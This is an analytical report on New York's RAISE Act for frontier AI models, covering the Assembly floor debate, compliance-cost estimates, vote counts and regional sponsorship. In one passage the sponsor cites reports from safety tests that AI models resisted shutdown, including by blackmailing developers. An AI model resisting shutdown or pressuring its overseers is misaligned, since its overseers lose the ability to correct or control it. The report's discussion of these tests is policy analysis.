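Republican senators voted without having heard their own party argue against the bill. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025) reports that the Assembly had already passed it, but PolicyRisk's timeline shows that the Senate passed it first and sent it to the Assembly, where Republicans then questioned Alex Bores about it. Some senators might have voted differently after that debate.

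## The Assembly debate: Republican objections and the sponsor's answers

Alex Bores answered questions about the RAISE Act on the Assembly floor for about 90 minutes on 12 June 2025. The Senate had already passed the bill without debate, so this was the only floor session in which Republicans questioned a sponsor about it.

At least six Republicans questioned the bill in the Assembly debate. They mostly asked how broadly it would apply, whether the federal government should handle the problem instead, and how the bill would affect the industry. None of their main objections was that companies should be free to release models they knew to be dangerous. Lester Chang came closest to rejecting the bill in principle, because he did not expect AI to kill anyone.

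| Member | Main objection or question | Kind | What it challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Blumencranz | Why should 110 deaths count and 87 not? | Scope | The drafting |
| Brian Maher | Could someone face penalties for using a spreadsheet? | Scope | The drafting |
| Daniel Norber | Would the bill frighten people, and could federal agencies do the job? | Public fear, federal role | Whether the state should act |
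| Mary Beth Walsh | Would a federal law be better, and would this one hold back AI in New York? | Federal role, competitiveness | Whether the state should act |
| Lester Chang | AI threatens money and secrets, not lives | Doubt about the risk | The need for the bill |
| Michael Novakhov | What problem would the bill prevent? | Doubt about the risk | The need for the bill |

The cost of compliance also came up repeatedly, and Bores kept putting it at one full-time employee. Steven Otis, a Democrat who became a cosponsor in the days before the vote, spoke for the bill.

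Members had probably decided how to vote before the debate began, but the Republicans' questions show which arguments they thought worth making in public. A member who asks a hostile question may still vote yes.

### The threshold of 100 people

Blumencranz asked Bores to imagine that a frontier model committed a crime that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. The bill would not count this as a critical harm, because its threshold is 100 people killed or seriously injured, but it would count a crash that killed 110. He asked why the law should treat the two crashes differently.

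Bores replied that the common law already dealt with liability after a disaster. He said the bill was meant to specify which disasters developers should plan for and test against, and he wanted to include only the most extreme ones. Blumencranz said, "So it's not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary." Bores agreed that picking any number meant making a choice.

The B print supports what Bores said about liability. In AGORA's copy of the text, the bill adds to the duties in other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies in place. But this would not guarantee the families of 87 victims any compensation. The bill gives them no new right to sue, so they would have to win under ordinary law against a company whose software had acted on its own, and courts have little experience with such cases.

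His point about planning is stronger than it may have sounded. A developer can't know in advance how many people will be on a plane that its model might crash. The bill's duties concern risk, and a model that can bring down a plane carrying 87 people can bring down a fuller one, so the developer would need the same precautions for both.

The smaller crash would probably be reportable too. A model acting on its own can cause a safety incident regardless of the death toll if there is evidence of an increased risk, and it would be hard to argue that a crash with 87 deaths provided none. The threshold therefore matters much less in practice than Blumencranz's example suggests.

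Blumencranz also described the bill's financial threshold as $1 billion in damage to "rights, money or property". The wording in the B print is "rights in money or property", which is narrower because it covers financial losses but not violations of civil rights.

He objected to the bill's drafting, and his objection was not clearly an argument for a weaker bill. Someone who thinks 87 deaths matter about as much as 110 could reasonably ask for a lower threshold, which would make the bill stricter.

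### Spreadsheets and start-ups

Maher asked about ordinary software, using the example of sorting 500 companies alphabetically in an Excel spreadsheet. He suggested that the sorting could discriminate against some ethnic groups, because names near the end of the alphabet might be more common among them, and asked whether the user would be liable.

Bores said no, because the bill created no new right for private individuals to sue and had no clauses on bias or discrimination. He also said that Excel did not meet the bill's definition of artificial intelligence and was certainly not a frontier model, given the computing power and money needed to train one.

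All four statements are accurate, but some answer the question better than others. Even without a private right to sue, the attorney general could seek civil penalties. The definition of artificial intelligence is also fairly broad, covering machine-based systems that automatically turn their inputs into a model and use it to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some everyday statistical software arguably fits that definition, though alphabetical sorting does not.

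The threshold for frontier models is enough to settle the matter without the other three points. Even if a spreadsheet program had a built-in frontier model, the person sorting the names would have no obligations under the act.

Maher's example fit the RAISE Act much less well than it fit S1169A, the algorithmic discrimination bill that the Senate passed the same day. Bores told him that bias was a real problem and that other legislation dealt with it. Maher may have been using the debate to raise a general worry about AI laws, or may have thought the RAISE Act was broader than it was.

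Opponents outside the chamber made a similar argument about small companies. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He is correct about any start-up that has not trained a frontier model, and very likely none of them has.

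Mowshowitz thought Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably the only existing model above the bill's computing threshold. That count may be too low, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. He also asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many companies the bill would cover by 2029. Its forecast was about six American companies training frontier models and about six more distilling models expensive enough to count. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but even if this one were five times too low, the bill would cover only about 60 companies.

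The American Innovators Network argues on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that start-ups would carry the same burdens as the largest companies, partly because the $100 million threshold applies to total costs over time. There is a little truth in this, since a company could become a large developer by distilling 20 models at slightly more than $5 million each, without ever paying for a $100 million training run. But spending on smaller, ordinary models would never count toward the total, and few start-ups would spend $100 million on distillation alone.

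### Washington or Albany

Norber asked whether New York could rely on existing federal agencies to regulate AI. Bores called it a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies." Republicans then held the White House and both houses of Congress. The reply was effective in a debate but did not address whether the agencies had the powers or expertise to regulate AI.

Walsh, who often speaks for the Republican conference on the floor, asked whether a federal solution would be preferable, and Bores agreed that it would. He gave a fuller answer in *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, published by the public radio station WRVO the week after the vote. He said that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that the federal government had done nothing so far and states could try out new ideas in the meantime.

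Bores and Walsh both preferred federal regulation of AI, so they disagreed mainly about what a state should do in the meantime. The B print does not fully reflect that preference, because it has no expiry date and no clause ending its duties if Congress passes a similar law. Congress could still override it, since federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, but companies might have to comply with both for a time.

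In June 2025, a federal solution could also mean either a national safety law, which would replace the RAISE Act with something similar, or the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives had passed in May as part of a tax bill. WRVO reported that a Senate committee had since softened the ban so that states could regulate AI if they gave up federal broadband money. Neither version of the ban replaced state safety duties with federal ones. Walsh's question fits support for either a national law or the ban, but a Republican who wanted only the ban did not accept the principle of the RAISE Act, as one who wanted a national safety law did.

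Norber also asked whether other states were adopting this kind of law. None had, because SB 1047 had been vetoed. Being first carried some risk for New York, because companies could later face different rules in different states, but in June 2025 they faced no conflicting state rules on frontier safety.

### The effect on AI in New York

Walsh asked whether the bill would help or hinder the development of AI in New York. Bores said it would help because it would protect developers from their own mistakes. This is plausible, since a disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against the whole industry. But that protection would benefit AI developers everywhere, and Walsh had asked about New York specifically.

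Tech:NYC, the main trade group opposing the bill, shared her concern. Its president, Julie Samuels, feared that the RAISE Act would discourage companies from developing AI in the state. The group, whose members include Google and Meta, told WRVO that it preferred a national standard but did not object to state regulation as such. It wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions about health care, rather than for the models themselves.

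Regulating by use works well for users the state can inspect, such as hospitals and banks, but badly against someone trying to make a biological weapon, because that person will not register for inspection. Regulating by use would also place duties on many more businesses than the RAISE Act did.

The American Innovators Network warns on its page that the act would drive businesses out, but a developer that moved its offices to another state would still have had to comply with the act. It could avoid those duties only by keeping its models out of New York, which would mean giving up a very large market.

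Bores also told Andrews that the bill was consistent with the state's own investment in AI. New York partly funds Empire AI, a research consortium of public and private institutions based at the University at Buffalo. The B print's exemption for academic research might not cover Empire AI directly, because a consortium is not itself a college, but this would matter only if the consortium had trained a frontier model.

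Several times in the debate, Bores pointed out that AI developers had asked for regulation. This helped him answer the charge that he was hostile to the industry, but it was weaker support for the bill itself, because a company can call for regulation in general and oppose every specific proposal. Google and Meta belonged to a trade group that opposed the bill.

### Doubts about the danger

Chang said he had training in AI and cybersecurity. He thought large companies were probably not planning anything nefarious and mostly wanted to sell products. He could see AI changing marketing, fashion and animation. "But I don't see deaths," he said. The dangers he saw were "scamming and stealing our secrets and money".

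Bores said he was more concerned about bioterrorism. He was fairly optimistic about theft and fraud because he expected AI to improve defenses against hacking.

The B print covers only part of what worried Chang. Developers would have to guard their models against theft and report serious cases. Fraud could count as critical harm if it caused $1 billion in losses, but only if the model committed it with no meaningful human intervention. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write thousands of scam emails would not count, however much money the victims lost. Chang argued that the harms the bill did address were not real, though he could fairly have argued that it ignored the most common ones.

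His point about the companies' motives does not count strongly against the bill, because the bill covers accidents and misuse by other people and would make sense even if every developer meant well. If the sponsors are right about the incentive to cut corners, a company's wish to sell products is a reason to regulate it, since a careful developer may lose customers to a faster one.

Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent. Bores again named bioterrorism and added that AI models sometimes resisted being shut down, even by blackmailing their developers. The blackmail reported that spring came from tests with invented scenarios, and models had not done it in ordinary use. Such tests are still relevant because they are meant to find dangerous behavior before a model is released.

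The B print's definition of critical harm and its testing rules address both of these dangers. But if a model resisted shutdown in a test, that would not automatically breach the act, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it was serious enough to report.

Norber worried that the bill would frighten the public. He said people had long argued over whether AI would end in a "Terminator 2 scenario" or be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and "we don't wanna scare anybody with this bill." He also worried that New York would be admitting that it needed protection from biological warfare.

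The bill's text acknowledged that danger, but AI companies had already done so. One of them was OpenAI, whose warning about biological threats Gounardes's office cited that day. The public would also see fairly little under the bill, since companies could redact their safety protocols and nobody had to publish the incident reports.

The day before the debate, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) presented a stronger argument against the bill's premise. Will Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets, accepted that protecting people from AI was an admirable goal but argued that the bill had the wrong target. In his view, the main obstacle to building a chemical or biological weapon is getting the materials, so governments should control those.

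He also argued that training a model to behave well does little to stop people who want to misuse it. He cited the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can still use a supposedly safe model maliciously. Companies were already responding with safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and live monitoring, and Rinehart thought they were moving faster than the law.

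The point about materials is serious, but controls on materials and safeguards on models can work together. A model that helps an attacker find a substitute for a restricted ingredient would make those controls less effective. His point about outside safeguards does not conflict with the B print, which requires "appropriate safeguards" without specifying what kind. A developer could meet that duty with filters and monitoring.

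### The claim about one full-time employee

Bores answered worries about regulatory burden by citing a memo from the bill's opponents. He told the Assembly that "they estimated that this would require one full-time employee to comply with."

He was most likely referring to Rinehart's article, in which Rinehart estimated the work at up to 2,810 hours in the first year, "effectively requiring a full-time employee". The figure matches, and the article came out on 11 June. This is not certain, because opponents circulated other documents. Mowshowitz reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill, and Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* quotes objections from an industry coalition.

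Rinehart produced the estimate by asking several leading AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier AI company would need to comply with it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about 2,080 hours a year for a full-time employee, that is the work of about half to one and a third employees in the first year and about an eighth to three quarters of one employee in each later year. Bores's figure was a fair summary of the first-year estimates but somewhat too high for later years.

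Rinehart drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He thought supporters of AI safety laws played down the cost of complying, and he took the wide range of answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be.

Three months earlier, Rinehart (2025) had tried the method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the work that other AI rules would require. For a proposed federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours per company. ChatGPT's was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He compared the chatbots' estimates only with official forecasts, not with hours that companies had actually worked, so the exercise could not show which were more accurate. He called all the estimates "heroic" and described the chatbots' answers as a gut check. Bores's most frequent answer on cost therefore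 relied on a method that its own author did not regard as definitive.

The article also described an outdated version of the bill, with the yearly audits, whistleblower protections and percentage-based fines that the sponsors had removed by 9 June. Rinehart complained that a company whose model had passed an audit would still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before deploying it. That complaint no longer applied once the audits were removed, though his objection to keeping records for five years still did.

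*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned document written with the chatbot Claude, gives a rough idea of how much the removed duties mattered. Its totals of 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in later years are close to the top of Rinehart's range, though it is unclear whether it is one of the estimates he used. Its list of duties matches the Senate's text of 3 June, which still included the audits.

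The document's totals are wrong. The hours it lists for the first year add up to 1,900 to 2,600, which is 200 less than its stated total at each end. Those for later years add up to 800 to 1,115, about a third less than stated. Leaving out the three main duties that the sponsors later removed (audits, whistleblower protections and a safety protocol before training) reduces the first year to between 1,250 and 1,750 hours and later years to between 490 and 680. By this estimate, complying with the B print would take less than one employee's time even in the first year, although the errors in addition make the document poor evidence for anything precise.

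The cost is small for companies of this size. Rinehart's earlier article gives $148 an hour as a typical rate for cybersecurity consultants. At that rate, his highest estimate, 2,810 hours, would cost about $416,000, which is less than half a percent of what any company the bill covered had spent on computing power.

Some critics thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract a company from dealing with the incident. Mowshowitz replied that two sentences would be enough, and the B print does require only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Deciding within three days whether an event qualified would be harder than writing the report, and could take engineers and lawyers much longer.

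Confusion about the audits continued after the vote. WRVO reported that companies' safety plans would be subject to third-party review, which the B print did not require. Later in 2025, Bores and Rinehart agreed to debate the bill in Manhattan at Unmuted's *AI Safety vs. American Speed*, and the event page listed "the real cost of audits" among the topics. If a radio station and the debate's organizers could make this mistake, some members who voted on 12 June may have made it too. A Republican who thought the bill still required audits would have had better reason to worry about cost than one who knew it didn't.

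The estimate of one employee also leaves out the largest possible cost, that of the deployment ban, which could force a company to delay or abandon a model that had cost more than $100 million to train. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* lists the ban as a risk but assigns no hours to it. The hours cover writing protocols, keeping records and filing reports, but not the engineering work of building new safeguards, although the big developers already did much of that. Bores could argue that a company should bear the cost of the ban if its model posed an unreasonable risk of mass death.

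## The Assembly vote

The Assembly passed the RAISE Act on the evening of 12 June 2025, after Alex Bores finished answering questions about it. Accounts usually give the vote as 119 to 22. The Assembly had 103 Democrats, so at least 16 of the yes votes must have come from Republicans.

The Republicans who voted probably divided about evenly, a much deeper split than in the Senate, where the only no vote came from a Democrat. The split did not affect the outcome, because Democrats could easily supply the 76 votes the bill needed.

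### What the trackers record

The main bill trackers show that the bill passed but do not name the members who voted no. Open States lists the Assembly passing the bill on 12 June, as number 656 on its calendar, but has no record of how members voted in either house.

PolicyRisk's combined total of 78 to 1 for "all roll calls" is misleading because it adds the 20 yes votes in the Senate Rules Committee to the 58 on the Senate floor and leaves out the Assembly. The Senate and Assembly floor votes add up to 177 to 23 on the usual figures.

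The Assembly's transcripts leave out vote totals too. In the New York State Assembly (2025) transcript for 16 June, the entry after each roll call notes only that the clerk announced the results. A transcript can still show whether there was a party vote and who explained their vote. The Assembly lists the names of those who voted yes and no in a separate floor votes section on each bill's page.

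Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) reported that night that both houses had approved the bill, but it cited the wrong version. It cited A6453A, the Assembly's version of 16 May, which very probably still required yearly outside audits. The Assembly voted on S6953-B, which did not require those audits and which at least 16 Republicans supported.

### How the parties must have divided

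The totals limit how the parties could have voted. Of the Assembly's 150 members, 119 voted yes and 22 voted no, so nine did not vote.

At least 16 of the 119 yes votes came from Republicans, because Democrats had at most 103 votes. The Republican count would be one higher for each Democrat who was absent or cast one of the 22 no votes, and for each Democratic seat that was vacant at the time.

The table shows four ways of reaching 119 to 22. The first three assume that every no vote came from a Republican.

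| Assumption | Democrats: yes / no / not voting | Republicans: yes / no / not voting |
|---|---|---|
| All nine missing members were Republicans | 103 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 22 / 9 |
| Absences matched each party's share of seats | 97 / 0 / 6 | 22 / 22 / 3 |
| All nine missing members were Democrats | 94 / 0 / 9 | 25 / 22 / 0 |
| Absences matched seats, and five Democrats voted no | 92 / 5 / 6 | 27 / 17 / 3 |

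The second row is the most natural starting point, and it has Republicans exactly tied. The first and third rows are unlikely extremes, but even in those the Republican vote would have been fairly close, either 25 to 22 for the bill or 22 to 16 against it.

The totals do not show whether any Democrat voted no. Assembly Democrats sometimes break with their party. City & State's *Heading home, here’s what lawmakers got done in the last legislative week* (2025) notes that several Democrats in each house voted against a bill letting terminally ill patients seek medication to end their lives. The RAISE Act involved no comparable moral or religious question, and 45 of the 103 Assembly Democrats had sponsored it, so probably few Democrats voted no. If any did, Republicans were more favorable to the bill than the second row suggests.

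### Cosponsors and questioners

The trackers also do not show how the three Republican cosponsors, Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Michael Tannousis, voted. They very probably voted yes if they were present, because all three kept their names on the bill and both Republican cosponsors in the Senate voted for it.

Even if all three Republicans whom Bores had recruited as cosponsors voted yes, at least 13 other Assembly Republicans also voted for the bill.

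It is harder to tell how the six Republicans known to have questioned Bores voted. Lester Chang and Michael Novakhov probably voted no, since they doubted the need for the bill. The other four raised points consistent with either vote.

If all six voted no, at least 16 other members did too. Opposition was therefore broader than it appeared in the debate, and most members who voted no probably never questioned Bores about the bill.

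### Whether the Republicans took a party position

The meaning of a Republican's vote depends on the kind of roll call the Assembly held. If it was an ordinary fast roll call, each of the 22 opponents had to register a no vote, and some Republican yes votes could have come from members with no opinion on the bill.

If the Assembly held a party vote with the Republican conference opposed, at least 16 Republicans must have individually broken with their conference. That would be strong evidence of support for the bill. The 22 no votes would be weaker evidence of opposition, since some could have come from members who did nothing.

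City & State and Bloomberg Law do not report that the Republican conference announced a position. They also do not quote Minority Leader Will Barclay or name anyone who explained a vote.

The totals make a party vote against the bill somewhat less likely. A conference has little reason to announce that it opposes a bill when about half of its members will support it. An announcement would also have made it easier to vote no than yes, but no more than 22 of the 47 Republicans voted no. This inference could be wrong if the conference announced a position and an unusually large number of members ignored it.

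On 16 June, Walsh asked Harry Bronson, sponsor of the bill to shield providers and patients of abortion and gender-affirming care, whether it expanded an earlier law and which kinds of care it covered. She then announced her conference's no vote. She also questioned Bores about the RAISE Act, but she regularly asks sponsors to clarify their bills, so her questions do not show that she announced a no vote on that bill too.

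### Comparison with more partisan votes

With everyone present, a strict party-line vote in the Assembly would be 103 to 47. With nine members absent, in proportion to party size, it would be about 97 to 44. The RAISE Act received half that many no votes.

The shield bill was the clearest partisan vote in the days around the RAISE Act, because the two conferences announced opposing positions on it. Accounts of the vote don't give the total, so they don't show how many members voted with their conference.

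At the end of the session, the Assembly also passed a bill to end a subsidy for new gas connections, after a long debate and what City & State calls "a relatively close final vote". City & State doesn't give figures, but if that description is right, a fair number of Democrats must have opposed the bill or stayed away, since they would win a strict party-line vote by 56. The RAISE Act, by contrast, mostly split the Republicans.

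O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) reports that the One Fair Price Act, a priority of Attorney General Letitia James, passed the Assembly 100 to 42 and the Senate 39 to 21 that year. The summary does not divide the votes by party, and a few seats may have changed hands since 2025, but the number of votes against the bill was close to the full number of Republicans in each house. This suggests nearly united Republican opposition in both houses, which the RAISE Act did not face in either.

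### The Conservative Party's ratings

The Conservative Party of New York State is small but influences many Republicans. New York lets a candidate run on more than one party's ballot line and adds the votes together, so a Republican with the Conservative nomination can win votes from people who prefer not to vote on the Republican line. Each year the Conservative Party rates legislators by their votes on selected bills. When it selects a bill, Republicans know the party is watching how they vote on it.

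The Conservative Party of New York State did not include the RAISE Act among the bills it used to rate legislators for 2025. Its *Two House Voted Upon Bills* lists 17 bills on which both houses voted, plus three for the Senate alone and three for the Assembly alone. The party therefore rated Assembly members on 20 bills, of which it opposed 16 and supported four.

The party had not finished its list before the RAISE Act came up. The list includes at least five measures from City & State's report on the end of the session: the shield bill, the gas bill, medically assisted death, new judicial districts and changes to the prison system. The party had also taken positions on other bills by Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor. It opposed one on school speed zones and supported one on handling evidence in sexual offense cases.

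The party opposed some bills partly because of their cost to business. It objected to a recycling bill as "extreme anti-business" and to a bill affecting health care companies because of its unintended costs. It could have made the same complaint about the RAISE Act, as the technology industry's lobbyists did.

The list also leaves out S1169A, the algorithmic discrimination bill that passed only the Senate. The party apparently did not judge legislators on AI regulation that year.

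A Republican could therefore vote either way on the RAISE Act without affecting this rating. The 22 opponents probably had other reasons for voting no, though the party or its local leaders could still have spoken to members privately. Republicans often oppose bills that the party does not rate. For example, fifteen Republican senators voted against the speed limiter bill on the same day, and that bill is not on the list either.

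### Why the two Republican conferences differed

Both houses voted on the same text on the same day, so neither a late amendment nor a change in the news explains the difference between their votes. The Conservative Party's list and Republican sponsorship also do not explain it, since the list left the bill out for both houses and few Republicans sponsored it in either.

The clearest difference between the chambers is that the Assembly debated the bill. Assembly members could listen to about 90 minutes of questions, mostly from Republicans, while senators heard only the sponsor's short description. An undecided Republican therefore had more reason to vote no in the Assembly than in the Senate.

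The Assembly debate may not have changed many votes, and it may have happened because some Republicans already opposed the bill. Putting a bill on the Assembly's debate list does not guarantee a debate. On 16 June the majority leader put a bill on car makers' subscription fees on the list, and it passed without any questions. The shield bill went to debate because someone asked the sponsor for an explanation. If the RAISE Act followed the same routine, at least one Assembly member wanted it discussed, while no senator asked for a debate.

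Assembly Republicans also had more time to find objections, because an Assembly committee approved the bill two weeks before the floor vote, while no Senate committee approved it until the day of the vote. Some may have judged the bill by its stricter version and not changed their minds after the sponsors removed the audits.

The Senate was also under more time pressure. According to City & State, it passed 810 bills in roughly the last week of its session, while the Assembly passed 467 in its final eight days. The Senate voted on the RAISE Act on the night it finished its work for the year, whereas the Assembly kept meeting until early on 18 June. Senators had less time for each bill and were more eager to finish. This helps explain why they let the RAISE Act through without discussion, but it explains their votes less well, since many Republican senators still voted no on other bills that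 day.

Lobbying by technology companies could have played a part, though City & State does not say which house they focused on. They may have focused on the Assembly because the bill began there and Bores was its best-known advocate, or they may have lobbied both houses equally and found Assembly Republicans more receptive.

Alternatively, the two Republican conferences may have differed less in their opinions than in how their votes were counted. If the Assembly held a party vote with Republicans opposed, an indifferent Republican would have been recorded as a no there but as a yes in the Senate, so the same level of indifference would have produced very different totals. The near-even split makes this explanation less likely, for the reason given above, but ruling it out would require the transcript for 12 June.

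The best explanation is probably that the debate and the earlier committee stage gave Assembly Republicans more chances to learn what the bill did and to hear criticism of it from their own side. If so, the Assembly vote better reflects what Republican legislators thought of the bill, and the Senate vote mainly shows that no Republican senator cared enough to oppose it. Differences between the members, including where their districts were, could also have contributed.

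## Upstate and downstate members

Party predicted support for the RAISE Act much better than region did. Upstate members sponsored the bill less often than downstate members, partly because upstate elects more Republicans. The gap among Democrats is small, and it shrinks sharply if the boundary between the regions is drawn a few counties farther north.

### Sponsors by district

BillTrack50 lists 48 Assembly sponsors, nine of them from upstate, and 17 Senate sponsors, five of them from upstate. The table compares these numbers with the number of seats in each region. Five districts cross the regional boundary, and each is counted in the region where its member lives. Only one of those five members, Senator Pete Harckham of Westchester, sponsored the bill.

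| Group | Upstate share of seats | Upstate share of sponsors | Upstate members who sponsored | Downstate members who sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, all | 35% | 19% | 9 of 53 (17%) | 39 of 97 (40%) |
| Assembly Democrats | 25% | 18% | 8 of 26 (31%) | 37 of 77 (48%) |
| Assembly Republicans | 57% | 33% | 1 of 27 (4%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Senate, all | 35% | 29% | 5 of 22 (23%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
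| Senate Democrats | 24% | 27% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Senate Republicans | 55% | 50% | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

In the Assembly, downstate members were more than twice as likely as upstate members to sponsor the bill. The regions' different party make-up accounts for a third to a half of that gap, depending on which region's party mix is used as the standard. The rest comes from differences between upstate and downstate members of the same party, mostly among Democrats.

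The party gap is larger than the regional gap and appears in both regions. An upstate Assembly Democrat was about eight times as likely to sponsor the bill as an upstate Republican, and about three times as likely as a downstate Republican.

In the Senate, the small gap in sponsorship rates between upstate and downstate members is due entirely to the regions' different party makeup. Upstate Democrats sponsored the bill at a slightly higher rate than downstate Democrats, and the rates for upstate and downstate Republicans were almost the same.

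The Assembly count is only weak evidence that upstate Democrats were less keen on the bill. Four or five more upstate signatures would have matched the downstate rate, and a random draw of 45 names from the 103 Assembly Democrats would include eight or fewer from upstate about one time in ten.

The Senate result depends even more on a few late sponsors. When the B print came out on 9 June, Patricia Fahy was the only sponsor among the ten upstate Democratic senators, compared with ten sponsors among the 31 downstate Democrats. That gap of 22 percentage points disappeared after Michelle Hinchey, Rachel May and Lea Webb, all upstate Democrats, signed on.

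### Sponsors near Bores

Alex Bores's recruiting may explain some of the Assembly gap. His district is in Manhattan, and eight of the 12 Assembly members who live there sponsored the bill, including Bores. The rate for all other downstate Democrats was 45%, still above the upstate rate but closer to it.

The order in which members joined also fits this explanation. On the New York State Assembly's late-March list, only two of the 18 sponsors were from upstate: Pat Burke of Buffalo and Donna Lupardo, who lives near Binghamton. Six of the 27 Democrats who joined later (22%) were from upstate, which is close to the upstate share of Democratic seats. Bores may have first asked the colleagues he knew best.

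The eight upstate Democrats who sponsored the Assembly bill represented districts in or around Buffalo, Rochester, Syracuse, Ithaca, Binghamton and Albany. The Hudson Valley north of Westchester and Rockland had no Assembly sponsors, although Democrats held five of its eight seats.

### Moving the Hudson Valley

Some New Yorkers consider the Hudson Valley part of downstate. The next table moves eight Assembly seats and three Senate seats in the region, mainly in Orange, Sullivan, Ulster, Dutchess and Columbia counties, from upstate to downstate.

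| Group | Upstate members who sponsored | Downstate members who sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, all | 9 of 45 (20%) | 39 of 105 (37%) |
| Assembly Democrats | 8 of 21 (38%) | 37 of 82 (45%) |
| Assembly Republicans | 1 of 24 (4%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Senate, all | 4 of 19 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) |
| Senate Democrats | 3 of 8 (38%) | 12 of 33 (36%) |
| Senate Republicans | 1 of 11 (9%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |

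Downstate Assembly Democrats still sponsored the bill more often than upstate Assembly Democrats, but their lead falls from 17 percentage points to seven. In the Senate, the regional difference within each party almost disappears. The gap between the parties hardly changes in either house.

Leaving out Manhattan as well would reduce the gap among Assembly Democrats to three points. This comparison calls for some caution, because trying enough boundaries can make a small gap disappear. But a strong regional divide would depend less on five Hudson Valley Democrats and a dozen Manhattan ones.

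### The members who voted no

Jeremy Cooney of Rochester, the only senator to vote no, is an upstate Democrat. One unexplained vote cannot show a regional pattern, and the rest of the roll call is evidence against one. All 12 upstate Republican senators were present, and the clerk counted each as a yes.

Unlike the vote on the RAISE Act, other votes that day cut across party lines. Eight bills after the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate passed an amendment to the Tax Law by 44 to 15. Five Democrats, all from suburban, Staten Island or upstate districts, joined ten Republicans in voting no. The other 11 Republicans present voted yes.

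The regional difference was clearer on S1169A, the algorithmic discrimination bill. The clerk named nine Republicans as opponents. Six were from upstate, half of the upstate Republican senators, and three were from downstate, a third of the nine downstate Republicans present. Upstate Republicans may have been more wary of AI rules that reached ordinary employers, but with so few senators, a change of two votes could erase the difference or make it much larger.

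Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* gives the Assembly party split that the bill trackers leave out. Democrats voted 95 to 0 for the bill and Republicans 24 to 22, so every no vote came from a Republican. These figures match the usually reported total of 119 to 22.

Region alone therefore cannot explain the Assembly opposition. None of the 26 upstate Democrats voted no, and at least 18 voted yes, since only eight Democrats in the whole house did not vote. If being from upstate had been a strong reason to oppose the bill, at least a few of these Democrats would probably have voted no.

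Republicans could still have split by region. Mowshowitz does not name the 22 who voted no, but seat counts limit how many could have come from each region. Only 20 Assembly Republicans were from downstate, so at least four of the 24 Republican yes votes came from upstate. If the two downstate cosponsors voted for their own bill, at least four of the no votes also came from upstate. Opposition in proportion to seats would mean 12 or 13 upstate no votes, but the true number could be anywhere from four to 22, so the totals are consistent with either a sharp regional split or none.

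### The Republicans who asked questions

Four of the six Republicans known to have questioned Bores on the floor were from downstate. Lester Chang and Michael Novakhov represent Brooklyn, and Jacob Blumencranz and Daniel Norber represent Nassau County on Long Island. The other two were Brian Maher, who lives in Orange County, and Mary Beth Walsh, whose district is mostly in Saratoga County, north of Albany.

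Four of the six Republican questioners were from downstate, although downstate members held 43% of the party's Assembly seats. If region made no difference, four or more of the six would still come from downstate about one time in five. Counting the Hudson Valley as downstate would add Maher, bringing the total to five of six.

The two members who most clearly doubted the need for the bill, Chang and Novakhov, were both from Brooklyn, which suggests that resistance did not come mainly from upstate. Walsh regularly speaks for the whole conference, so little can be inferred about her region from her part in the debate.

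### Where the Republican cosponsors came from

The five Republican cosponsors were spread across the state. Assemblymember Keith Brown and Senator Tony Palumbo both live in Suffolk County, on eastern Long Island. Assemblymember Michael Tannousis represents parts of Staten Island and Brooklyn. Assemblymember Josh Jensen lives in Greece, a suburb of Rochester. Senator George Borrello represents five counties in far western New York, including Chautauqua and Cattaraugus.

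Three of the 30 downstate Republicans in the legislature signed, compared with two of the 39 upstate Republicans. Two more upstate signatures would have made the rates about equal, so the difference means very little.

Positions on the bill did not follow a clear pattern by county either. Two of the five cosponsors came from Suffolk County. None came from neighboring Nassau, and two Nassau members questioned the bill. In Monroe County, which includes Rochester and its suburbs, a Republican cosponsored the bill in the Assembly and a Democrat cast the only vote against it in the Senate. Two Democratic Assembly members from the county, Jen Lunsford and Demond Meeks, were also sponsors.

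Republican support extended beyond the New York City area. Borrello, one of the cosponsors, represents a district about as far from the city as any in the state.

### What upstate members said about the bill

Upstate members of both parties seem to have said very little in public about safety duties for frontier models. The clearest comments came from two Republicans, Walsh and Maher, in questions they asked during the Assembly debate. None of their questions was specific to upstate.

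The upstate Democrats who sponsored the bill gave almost no public explanation for doing so, so it is hard to know whether they saw it differently from their downstate colleagues. Their silence is unsurprising, since the bill directly affected only a few large companies.

Upstate audiences mostly heard the case for the bill from Bores. WXXI News (2025), Rochester's public broadcaster, reported his argument that states should be free to experiment. Its report, like WRVO's, wrongly mentioned third-party review, so a Rochester reader could have thought the bill was stricter than it was.

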